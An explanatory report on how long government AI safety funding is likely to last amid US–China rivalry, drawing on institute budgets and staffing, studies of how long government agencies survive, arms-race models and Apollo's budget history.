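# Geopolitical rivalry and the durability of government AI safety funding

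## What is being funded, and what it means for funding to last

Government AI safety funding is public money for finding out what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how to prevent it. This kind of funding is recent. The United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Other governments followed, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts ten member institutes in the international network that runs joint tests.

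Governments justify this spending partly as protection for the public and partly as a way to compete with other states, above all in the rivalry between the United States and China. Governments have funded large programmes because of such rivalries before, and some shrank quickly while others are still running. Whether AI safety funding will last depends in part on which of these programmes it resembles.

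### What the money buys

The testing institutes get most of the attention. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading companies' models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until late 2026.

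Governments give out some of the money as research grants; AISI puts its grant funding at over £15 million. Some pays for standards, which are written methods that companies and agencies can follow. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives a person attempting a task.

Enforcement staff are a separate expense, and the European Union has gone furthest here. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower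 figure for the evaluation unit. By either count, the people who can examine a frontier model are a minority of the office.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on a checklist of such items: a national research body, a dedicated funding programme, a published method of risk assessment, at least one public report since 2024, research by domestic institutions, and participation in international work. The checklist is useful for seeing what exists, but it hardly measures whether any of it continues, since a government could publish one report, dissolve the team behind it and keep the point for it.

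### What testing needs, and why it decays

Evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, methods and access to models that let a government test AI systems itself. Adan and colleagues also include the funding and agreements that keep these available over time. In one of their cases, researchers at Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a joint exercise in July 2025. There is no published evidence that Kenya ran the models. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing power of its own, so other institutes ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with their own instruments.

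People are the largest cost. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the US centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, compared with roughly $15 million in fiscal year 2026. IFP put the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. On those proportions, about 85% of the $84 million would go to staff and overheads, so cutting such a budget would mostly mean cutting staff.

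Testing bodies can also lose staff without any budget cut. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes candidates for the AI Security Institute (AISI) as among the most heavily recruited people in their fields, used to going from application to first day in about a week. The commission let AISI hire a small number of them outside the normal open competition, by a route it describes as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. AISI's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, offers £65,000 to £145,000, and a technical allowance on top of base salary makes up nearly half of the highest figure. Governments also recruit from each other. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions an early member of the EU safety unit who came from AISI. It also reported that the AI Office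 still had no head for that unit and no lead scientific adviser. The European Commission had filled the adviser's post by August 2026, two years after the office opened.

Tests of AI models go out of date faster than staff leave. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a set of hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each, the longest being 12 hours. It uses these to estimate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months on a November 2025 estimate and every 4.7 months on a February 2026 one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the set could no longer measure the limit of its ability, and AISI began building harder tests. IFP's budget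 assumes that test suites, once built, can "run for many years" before they need major updates, which would let the US centre move its engineers to other work. AISI's experience is strong evidence against that assumption, at least for hacking, and if it is typical, funders will have to keep paying for new tests.

Each test also takes more computing than it used to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had capped its models at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the cap was raised, about 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. For the best models, moving from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated length of task they could complete from about 2 hours to about 14. An institute that cannot afford the larger runs will publish estimates that are too low. Falling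 prices per token offset some of this, though AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones did.

Government testers also need access to models. American testing relies on NIST's voluntary agreements with developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Britain's AISI cannot compel a company to disclose anything, and that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company withholds a model before release. The EU can now demand access where necessary. Access to one version of a model loses value quickly. For example, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first round of testing, and the newer version completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. Steady funding cannot guarantee access under a voluntary system, but a developer has little reason to give an unreleased model to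 a team that no longer has the staff to test it.

Adan and colleagues conclude that project funding suits single evaluations but is a poor way to maintain the ability to evaluate. All twelve African projects in their sample ran on grants, company credits or time slots that ended. The sample is small and they chose it for visibility, but the problem is general. A team that loses its funding for two years cannot pick up where it stopped, because by then its tests measure too little, its staff have other jobs and its agreements cover old models.

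### The rivalry justification and three ways it fails

The rivalry justification is the argument that a government must fund a programme because a competing state will otherwise gain an advantage. It is easy to find in the American case. NIST's page on the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's tasks. AISI, by contrast, describes its purpose as informing governments so that they can keep the public safe. Few programmes rest on one argument, and the US centre also tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers that would exist even if China had no AI industry. Measuring how far American companies lead Chinese ones, however, only makes sense while the two countries are competing.

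The justification can stop working in three ways. First, the programme may achieve its publicly stated goal. Apollo, the American Moon programme, is the usual example, though its budget began to fall well before the first landing. Second, the rival may collapse, fall behind or come to terms. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, lost its rival when the Soviet Union ended, but work on missile defence continued. Third, the rivalry may continue at full strength while the money goes to another priority, such as a war, deficit reduction or a different programme in the same contest.

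These failures call for different remedies. A programme that could lose funding once it meets its goal needs an open-ended goal. AI testing is fairly safe here, since every new model raises the same questions again, unless a government decides that the purpose was to win a race and that it has won. A programme that could lose funding if the rivalry cools needs a second justification that does not depend on the rivalry. Neither remedy helps much against a competing priority, because the money can go to something that serves the rivalry better. In AI the obvious candidate is faster development, which a government can defend with the same argument it once used for testing.

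The three are hard to tell apart after the fact. The date of a cut is the best clue, but a programme that builds something expensive usually spends most of its money before the thing is finished, so its budget can fall before the goal is met even if no one has lost interest. Wars and deficits also tend to arrive while rivalries are changing, and a budget line shows only the combined effect of all these pressures.

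### Money, organization and task

Durability is how far a programme keeps its money, staff and original task after the conditions that led to it have changed. A programme can keep some of these and lose others.

Suppose a government fears that a rival is ahead in AI and opens a Model Testing Bureau, with 100 staff and 40 million a year, to check before release whether each large model could help with weapons. Five years later, the rival has fallen behind. The bureau still has its name, building, staff and budget, but 85 of the staff now certify AI products for export. The bureau has lasted if judged by its budget or organization chart, but only 15 people still do the work that the legislature originally paid for. This is a change of justification, in which a programme keeps going by adopting a new reason for its existence.

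Suppose instead that the legislature closes the bureau, and the defence ministry hires thirty of its testers, gives them 15 million a year and takes over their test suite. The organization and most of its funding are gone. The original task continues on a smaller scale, but with twice as many people working on it as in the case where the bureau survived.

AISI's original task has narrowed without disappearing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes to its mandate in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security, although it describes the later change as mainly making the earlier one official. AISI still lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas. The government departments around AISI have changed too. AISI's own description places it in the Department for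 Science, Innovation and Technology, but a House of Commons committee letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), went to an AI minister who sits in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Funding can also last without being large enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. An office that stayed at a quarter of that size for ten years would have durable funding but, if Pour Demain is right, too few staff to do its job.

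### Measuring how much money remains

The retained share is a programme's lowest later annual budget divided by its peak budget, both in constant prices:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\min_{t>p}\,(B_t/P_t)}{B_p/P_p}$$

Here $B_t$ is the budget in year $t$, $P_t$ is the price level in that year, and $p$ is the year in which the inflation-adjusted budget was highest.

Suppose a programme receives 100 million at its peak and 70 million four years later, its lowest budget since. With inflation at 3% a year, prices have risen by a factor of 1.03⁴, or about 1.126. Dividing 70 by 1.126 gives 62.2, so the programme retains about 62% of its peak after inflation, compared with 70% before adjustment. Inflation also reduces what a flat budget can buy. If AISI's £66 million stayed the same for four years at that rate, it would end up buying what about £59 million buys at the start.

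The measure has several limitations. It uses the lowest year, so it ignores any later recovery. For a given peak, the figure can only stay level or fall as more years pass, which makes young programmes look more durable, and it cannot be calculated for a programme now at its peak. General inflation is also a poor guide to the cost of AI testing, because salaries and computing needs do not follow it. The most serious limitation is that the exporting bureau in the invented case would score close to 90%.

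### Who decides each year

How often a government reconsiders a programme's funding affects how soon a weaker justification shows up in its budget. In the United States, an authorization is a law that establishes a programme and may set a spending ceiling, but does not provide the money. The appropriation, normally annual, is the law that provides it, and the Constitution bars any payment from the Treasury without one, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Appropriations Process* (2022). A programme can therefore be authorized but have no money. Congress may also appropriate money for something it never authorized, because the separation rests on the House's and Senate's own rules. In that case, the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* notes, the appropriation serves as its own authorization. Such a programme can operate normally,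 but if one year's appropriation omits it, no other statute establishes it.

Britain plans over longer periods. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and their capital budgets until 2029–30. Parliament still approves the money each year, but a department knows roughly what to expect, and AISI can cite long-term commitments when it recruits. However, a multi-year settlement covers the department as a whole, and ministers can still move money between the bodies inside it. It also means ministers make many funding decisions at once, so a programme that is safe for three years may face a large cut in the fourth.

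### The evidence and its limits

Statistical studies of agencies and programmes cover the most cases, but they are not controlled comparisons, because nobody can give one agency a foreign rival and withhold it from an otherwise identical one. Budget histories of Apollo, missile defence, the years after 1991 and earlier government testing bodies show the order of events in detail. These histories are few, most are American, and historians remember the big programmes better than the ones that quietly closed. Opinion polls record what people say they would fund, which is only loosely tied to what legislatures do fund. The AI safety institutes are the most direct evidence, but their record covers three years, all during the contest with China, so no institute has yet had to justify its budget without a rival.

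## Statistical studies of how long agencies and programmes survive

Political scientists long said that a government agency, once created, lasts for ever. Anthony Downs, an American economist, made the idea testable in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) by arguing that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. If Downs was right, an AI safety institute mainly has to survive its first few years. Later researchers who counted agencies reached very different totals, largely because they counted different things.

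### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 US federal agencies he listed from 1923, 27 (about 15%) had disappeared by 1973, a risk of roughly one in 300 a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found nearly the opposite. He used the United States Government Manual, the official handbook of the federal government, to follow 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work.

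Most of the gap comes from when each man started counting. Kaufman compared two dates, so he missed agencies that opened and closed between them, such as one that ran from 1933 to 1943. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) traced 63 federal bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936, and found that 54% lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman's total includes none of these closures. Glor (2013) makes the same objection to comparing two dates in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*

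Kaufman and Lewis also studied different sets of agencies. Kaufman's agencies had already survived the risks young agencies face, and he took them only from the executive departments, which house many of the oldest functions of the state. He admitted that this selection favoured continuity. Lewis followed each agency from its first year and included independent agencies.

Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about what counts as an agency's death. According to Glor, Kaufman required an agency and all its parts to disappear. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when some of its staff carried on elsewhere. The difference matters because governments reorganize far more often than they stop doing something. Glor reports that Peters and Hogwood (1988) examined 2,245 changes to US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982 and classed 14% as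 outright terminations and 49% as successions, in which a new body replaced an old one. The 59% is therefore a fair estimate of how often an agency loses its separate identity, but it overstates how often the work ends.

A sample that follows agencies from their creation is the better guide for a new AI safety institute, though Lewis left out advisory commissions, research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and offices too small for the Manual. A testing team inside a measurement agency might be excluded both as a research institution and for its size. Under his definition, the American institute would also count as surviving, because it is still part of NIST and a change of name alone is not a termination.

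### What raises the risk of closure

Lewis also asked which circumstances made closure more likely. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for survival data. The hazard is the risk that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then, and the model gives it the form

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline risk at age $t$, each $x$ is a circumstance such as a war, and each $\beta$ measures how much that circumstance affects the risk. When the sitting president came from a different party than the president in office at an agency's creation, the estimate of $\beta$ was 0.52, which multiplies the yearly risk by $e^{0.52}$, or about 1.7. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had fewer places from which to block a closure.

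These estimates apply to the American institute, which a Democratic administration set up and which came under a Republican president and Congress in January 2025. An opposing president and unified government together multiply the risk by $e^{0.52+0.67}$, or a little over three. The rivalry with China was no weaker that month, so the justification based on it could stay intact while the risk to the institute tripled.

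Agencies founded by statute had about half the termination risk of those the executive created alone. A statute is harder to undo, but Congress may also be more likely to pass one for an agency that already has broad support, which probably explains some of the difference.

War is the closest circumstance to foreign rivalry in this study. Lewis found that the risk of closure was about two and a half times higher during the years of the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars. He attributes this to Congress giving presidents more freedom to reorganize the government when they need to mobilize. A government that takes a contest seriously may therefore break up bodies it created for that contest. If a defence ministry absorbed a testing institute, and the institute's name and functions changed with the move, this would count as a closure in the statistics even if every tester kept their job and the budget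 grew.

### The most dangerous years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to test Downs's claim about age. They dropped temporary agencies and some misclassified ones. Of the remaining 398, 227 (57%) had closed by the end of 1997. The median agency lasted 12 years. A constant risk of closure of about 5.6% a year would produce the same median.

Their theory starts from how little a politician can know about a new agency. Evidence arrives rarely and in lumps, as a scandal, an accident or a public failure. Let $Z(t)$ be the total loss that an agency has caused by age $t$, and let $k$ be the loss that an average agency causes each year. The politician keeps track of the excess,

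$$S(t) = z_0 + Z(t) - kt,$$

where $z_0$ is the starting value, and closes the agency the first time $S(t)$ passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because a closure is almost impossible to reverse and waiting brings more information. A brand-new agency has had no time to fail, so its risk starts near zero. The risk climbs as the bad agencies give themselves away, then falls because most of those left are sound.

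The record fits a risk that rises and then falls better than it fits Downs's steady decline, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. Plotted directly, the risk is highest at about five years. Estimates for individual years cannot distinguish year two from year five, and the smoothed curves peak somewhere between five and 12 years. Carpenter and Lewis give five years in their abstract and 12 in their conclusion. By either figure, Britain's AISI, which turned three in November 2026, has its riskiest years ahead.

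Carpenter and Lewis also expected budget deficits to protect agencies, contrary to what most people assume. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay and in favours to its defenders, and another body usually has to take over its duties. The data supported this expectation. Each extra billion dollars of federal surplus, in 1995 prices, added 0.004 to the exponent in their model of closure risk, so a budget improvement of $102 billion (one standard deviation) raised the risk by about half. When they accounted for the number of new agencies opening each year, the effect shrank, losing statistical significance in one of their three models and becoming borderline in the other two. Some closures in years with stronger budgets may have made way for larger replacements.

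However, this does not mean that a testing programme is safe during deficits. Carpenter and Lewis counted only legal closures and deliberately left out cases where lawmakers had cut off an agency's money. If Congress permanently halved an institute's budget and dismissed half its testers, the institute's retained share would be 50%, but it would still be a survivor in this data.

### When the emergency passes

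The New Deal bodies are the closest thing to a test of whether agencies close once the reason for them has gone. Boin and colleagues traced 63 of them, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Party conflict explains little of this loss, since 83% of the closures happened under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the same combination that had created the bodies.

Eight of the 63 were relief organizations, which dealt with the poverty and unemployment of the Depression. They lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. In the fullest model of agency location, a relief organization's risk relative to other bodies at age $t$ is

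$$e^{-10.24 + 6.44 \ln t}$$

The relief bodies' risk of closing, relative to that of other bodies, is far below 1 in the early years, reaches 1 just before age five and climbs steeply afterwards. Boin and colleagues conclude that the relief bodies lost their reason for existing as the Depression eased. The timing supports this, but the size of the effect is unreliable. At age eight the formula gives a risk 23 times that of other bodies, but there are only eight cases, and the figure mostly reflects their closing at around the same time. Mobilization for the Second World War came in the same years, which reduced unemployment and gave the government other uses for the people and the money.

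Eleven of the bodies began with a sunset clause, which sets a date or condition for closure, but the researchers found no significant link between having one and closing sooner. If a rivalry works like the Depression, its programmes are safest while the threat is vivid and most at risk a few years after it recedes, regardless of how long the founding law says they should run.

### Counting programmes instead of agencies

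An agency can survive after most of its work has ended, so Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied programmes instead. *After Enactment* (2010) tracked deaths and spending changes among the federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. Like the studies of agencies, it found that political turnover matters. A programme was more at risk when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that enacted it.

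Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to laws after they pass, summarized their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He said that a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of dying or "mutating" into something else in each of its first ten years, which adds up to between a third and 40% over the decade. A separate study of federal credit programmes, Corder (2004), reviewed by Glor, found that 56% ended within 26 years.

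Counts of agencies tend to miss mutation, which a change of justification can easily cause. The hypothetical testing bureau that turned to certifying exports would be a survivor in a count of agencies and probably a mutation in a count of programmes. But both studies cover domestic programmes and leave out weapons and military research, where governments most often cite a rival as justification.

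### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation for decline is fading public attention. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an issue-attention cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, realizes how much a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest as another problem takes over. On this view, funding for a rivalry programme can fall while the rival is as strong as ever, because the contest has become familiar. A new shock, such as an unexpected advance by the rival, would revive the funding. Downs also thought that institutions founded at the height of public interest usually outlast it. If so, an AI safety institute should survive, but with less growth and public notice than at its founding.

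Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that war accustoms people to taxes they would have refused in peacetime. When the war ends, taxes and spending fall, but not to their earlier level, and civilian programmes take up the difference. This displacement effect predicts a lasting increase in total state spending, but programmes created for the emergency are unlikely to survive because the new civilian spending replaces their budgets. If the contest over AI worked this way, governments could end up spending permanently more on technology and almost nothing on testing.

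Policy feedback is the main explanation for why programmes persist. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt 2014) describes it as the way federal programmes alter the political arena in which lawmakers later decide their fate. According to Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), a programme gives people resources, and so a reason to defend it, and shapes what they believe the government owes them. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is the standard example. Recipients came to feel deeply entitled to it (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013), and it remains very popular even though its costs strain the federal budget.

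A rivalry programme that spreads contracts across many companies and districts can build this kind of support and then survive without the rival. Testing AI models builds very little, because it employs perhaps a hundred people in one place and its benefit is mostly the accidents it prevents, which nobody can point to. The companies being tested are its most obvious constituency, but their interests are mixed, since a government test can reassure customers but also delay a release.

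In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that broad reforms outlast the coalition behind them when they destroy the old arrangements and lead businesses and individuals to invest on the assumption that the reform will stay. Airline deregulation lasted because it remade the industry in ways that were hard to reverse. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left Congress free to create new ones, which it did. By this standard, a testing institute would be secure if developers, insurers and government buyers had built its results into their own decisions. They have little reason to do so if the tests are voluntary and the results don't commit anyone to anything.

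When a programme's geopolitical rival disappears, the attention cycle gives no reason to expect the money to return, but policy feedback implies that a programme with a strong constituency should continue almost as before. The size of that constituency is therefore more useful to look for in a budget history than the intensity of the original fear.

### Did US military spending follow Soviet spending?

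Military budgets are where researchers have looked most directly for the effect of a rival. Many of them began with a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who studied the causes of war. If $x$ is one country's military spending and $y$ is its rival's, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

The term $ky$ is the reaction to the rival, $ax$ is the restraint from the cost of existing forces, and $g$ stands for every motive that does not depend on the rival's spending. If $y$ stays constant, spending settles at $(ky+g)/a$. If the rival disappears, spending falls only to $g/a$.

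With invented values of $k = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$ and $g = 20$, and a rival that spends 300, the programme's spending settles at 250. If the rival's spending then drops to zero, the programme's spending declines towards 100 and is still about 155 after five years. The programme eventually retains 40% of its spending, all of it due to motives unconnected with the rival. Its durability therefore depends on the size of $g$ relative to $ky$, and one cannot infer either from a large budget during the contest.

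Statistical work on the United States gives some support to the reaction term. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett, in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (1992), found that Soviet spending, or the gap between Soviet and American spending, had more influence on changes in US military spending than public opinion did, and that public opinion had more influence than the federal deficit. The causes are hard to separate, because opinion itself responds to spending, as the thermostat model of public opinion predicts.

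Soviet military spending was also secret, so Americans were reacting to an estimate. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet military burden from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%, although the Soviet armed forces had not suddenly grown. Any coefficient therefore depends on whether the data use the figures officials believed at the time or the CIA's later corrections. Estimates of China's AI capabilities have a similar weakness, and the American institute produces some of them itself.

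Even if total military spending responded strongly to rivalry, that would be weak evidence about any single programme, because Congress can raise the military budget and cut a research project within it in the same year. A regression on total spending would show only the increase.

### The missing variable

The studies of agencies and programmes classify their cases by party, founding law, structure and age, but none records whether the founders relied on geopolitical rivalry to justify the agency or programme. A researcher could add this by reading the founding statutes and the hearings on them, but the coding would be difficult. Sponsors often mention a rival to win support for a programme they want for other reasons, and supporters may first use the argument years after a programme began.

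The records Lewis collected cover 52 years, and the Soviet Union existed for the first 46 of them. Even if every agency were coded correctly, only the records from 1992 to 1997 would show how agencies that existed because of the Soviet threat fared without it.

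## Apollo: funding that fell before the goal was met

The statistical studies leave out whether an agency's founders were thinking of a foreign rival. President John F. Kennedy's reasons for funding Apollo are on record because he taped some of the meetings in which he explained them. NASA, the US civilian space agency, achieved Apollo's goal in July 1969, when its budget had already been falling for four years.

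### How the Moon became the goal

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and on 12 April 1961 its cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. Days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, Kennedy wanted to announce something the United States had a strong chance of doing first.

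On 20 April, Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space project promised dramatic results "in which we could win". Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, answered for NASA that the United States had no chance of putting the first laboratory in orbit but, with a determined effort, might be first to fly people around the Moon. Eight days after Kennedy's request, Johnson (1961) reported in *Evaluation of Space Program* that a lunar landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the country could beat the Soviet Union.

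On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing by the end of the decade. He requested $531 million for fiscal year 1962 and estimated another $7–9 billion over the following five years. In public he described the effort as part of a worldwide battle between freedom and tyranny, but he also said that it was "not merely a race" and that American interest in space did not depend on what others did.

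In private, Kennedy said nearly the opposite. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, which Dwayne Day prepared from a tape of 21 November 1962, records him telling NASA's administrator, James Webb, that everything the agency did should be tied to reaching the Moon ahead of the Russians. He said that the Soviet Union had made the contest "a test of the system" and that he was "not that interested in space" for its own sake.

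Webb wanted a broader aim, American pre-eminence in space, and warned that NASA would lose support in universities and industry if the landing became the top priority. In effect, he was asking for a second justification that would still hold after a landing. Kennedy replied that work not essential to the landing was secondary.

The United States was then the only country committed to a Moon landing. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* notes that in late 1962 there was no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme and that Soviet leaders had not committed to a landing. They did so only in August 1964, according to the historian Asif Siddiqi, quoted in The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*.

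### The offer to go together

Kennedy was willing to give up the race if he got something in return. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) describes how Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in Vienna less than two weeks after his speech to Congress. Khrushchev wavered, then made disarmament a condition.

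By the summer of 1963 the programme was under attack at home. *Moonport*, a NASA history of the Apollo launch site, describes scientists asking whether the landing was worth the money and engineers it took. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, polled colleagues informally and found them overwhelmingly against it. On 18 September Kennedy told Webb that space had "lost a lot of its glamour" and that only a new Soviet feat would revive interest. In the recording, which the JFK Library (2011) released, he also says he could defend the programme more easily on grounds of national security than of prestige. The loss of interest closely matches Downs's attention cycle, since the Soviet Union was no weaker than it had been in 1961.

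Two days later Kennedy asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and suggested exploring a joint expedition (JFK Library, *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations*, 1963). His allies in Congress were bewildered. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's appropriations, wrote to ask whether Kennedy had changed his mind about a strong space programme. According to The Space Review, Thomas's subcommittee then came within one vote of cutting Kennedy's $5.7 billion request for NASA to $4.2 billion.

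On 18 September, before the speech, Kennedy and Webb were already discussing a cut to $5.15 billion, which Webb said would delay the landing by at least a year. Congress eventually provided $5.1 billion. The offer probably made the subcommittee vote closer, but most of the cut was coming anyway, so Apollo is not a clear case of a programme losing support as soon as its sponsor made peace with the rival.

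Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 ended talk of a joint mission. The Space Review argues that it also turned Apollo into a monument to him, which protected the programme for the next five years. If so, the landing had gained an unplanned justification that did not depend on the Soviet Union.

### Two peaks, a year apart

NASA's budget has two peaks, one in budget authority and one in outlays. Budget authority is the legal power to commit money, which Congress grants through appropriations. Outlays are the payments that follow, often a year or more later, as contractors deliver.

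NASA's budget authority peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Its outlays peaked at $5.9 billion in 1966, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* shows that NASA's share of all federal outlays also peaked that year, at 4.4%. The table below compares budget authority with the share of outlays. Its third and fourth columns use constant 1998 prices from *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*.

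| Fiscal year | Budget authority ($ million) | In 1998 prices ($ million) | Percentage of 1965 level, after inflation | Share of federal outlays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 964 | 4,545 | 19 | – |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 8,481 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 16,875 | 72 | 2.3 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 23,159 | 98 | 3.5 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 23,518 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 22,800 | 97 | 4.4 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 21,388 | 91 | 3.4 |
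| 1968 | 4,587 | 19,154 | 81 | 2.7 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 16,053 | 68 | 2.3 |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 14,431 | 61 | 1.9 |
| 1971 | 3,311 | 12,116 | 52 | 1.6 |
| 1972 | 3,307 | 11,510 | 49 | 1.5 |
| 1973 | 3,406 | 11,315 | 48 | 1.3 |
| 1974 | 3,037 | 9,664 | 41 | 1.2 |
| 1975 | 3,229 | 9,582 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 1976 | 3,550 | 9,551 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 1977 | 3,818 | 9,280 | 39 | 1.0 |

NASA's share of federal outlays exaggerates its loss of funding, because the share also falls when the rest of the government grows. Between 1966 and 1969 NASA's outlays fell by 28% in cash terms, but its share fell by almost half because total federal spending rose by more than a third.

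NASA's inflation-adjusted budget authority had fallen 32% from its peak by fiscal 1969, which ended on 30 June, three weeks before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July. Slightly more than half of the decline to the 1977 low came before the landing.

The retained share is

$$\frac{9{,}280}{23{,}518} \approx 0.39$$

NASA therefore kept about 39% of its peak budget, though that share depends on the price index. The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* adjusts with an index that NASA built for aerospace projects, whose costs rose faster than prices in general. With that index, the peak moves to fiscal 1964, the low moves to fiscal 1978, and the retained share drops to 32%, according to the figures reproduced in *Budget of NASA*.

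Both figures are for the agency. Apollo's own retained share was zero. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* records that in 1973 NASA stated in its budget proposal that the programme had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required". It would be odd to call that a failure when the programme had finished its job, so it is more useful to ask how much of the agency lasted without it.

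In 1962 Kennedy told Webb that without the Soviet contest he would have spread six or seven billion dollars over five or ten years. NASA was then planning to ask for about $6 billion for 1964 alone. That suggests annual spending of roughly a tenth to a quarter of the peak rate. The figures are loose because he made the remark in an argument, but NASA ended up keeping more funding than Kennedy thought space was worth for its own sake.

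### Why the money fell

Part of the fall came about because spending on a construction project usually peaks before the work is finished. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, finds that Apollo followed this pattern, with spending highest in 1966. Webb told Kennedy in September 1963 that NASA needed enough support in 1964 and 1965 "to get over the hump", after which spending would drop.

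That explains why Apollo's costs fell, but not why NASA's budget did, because the agency had other uses for the money and asked for it. For fiscal 1968 NASA requested $5.1 billion, nearly as much as at the peak. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, reports that Congress cut the request by $517 million. Apollo was half of the request and lost only $50.5 million, or 2%. Congress cut space science by 22% and Apollo Applications, the plan for using Apollo's hardware after the first landings, by 31%. It also cancelled a planetary programme called Voyager and all studies of advanced missions. Two years before the first landing, Congress was still funding Apollo almost in full but cutting the work planned to follow it.

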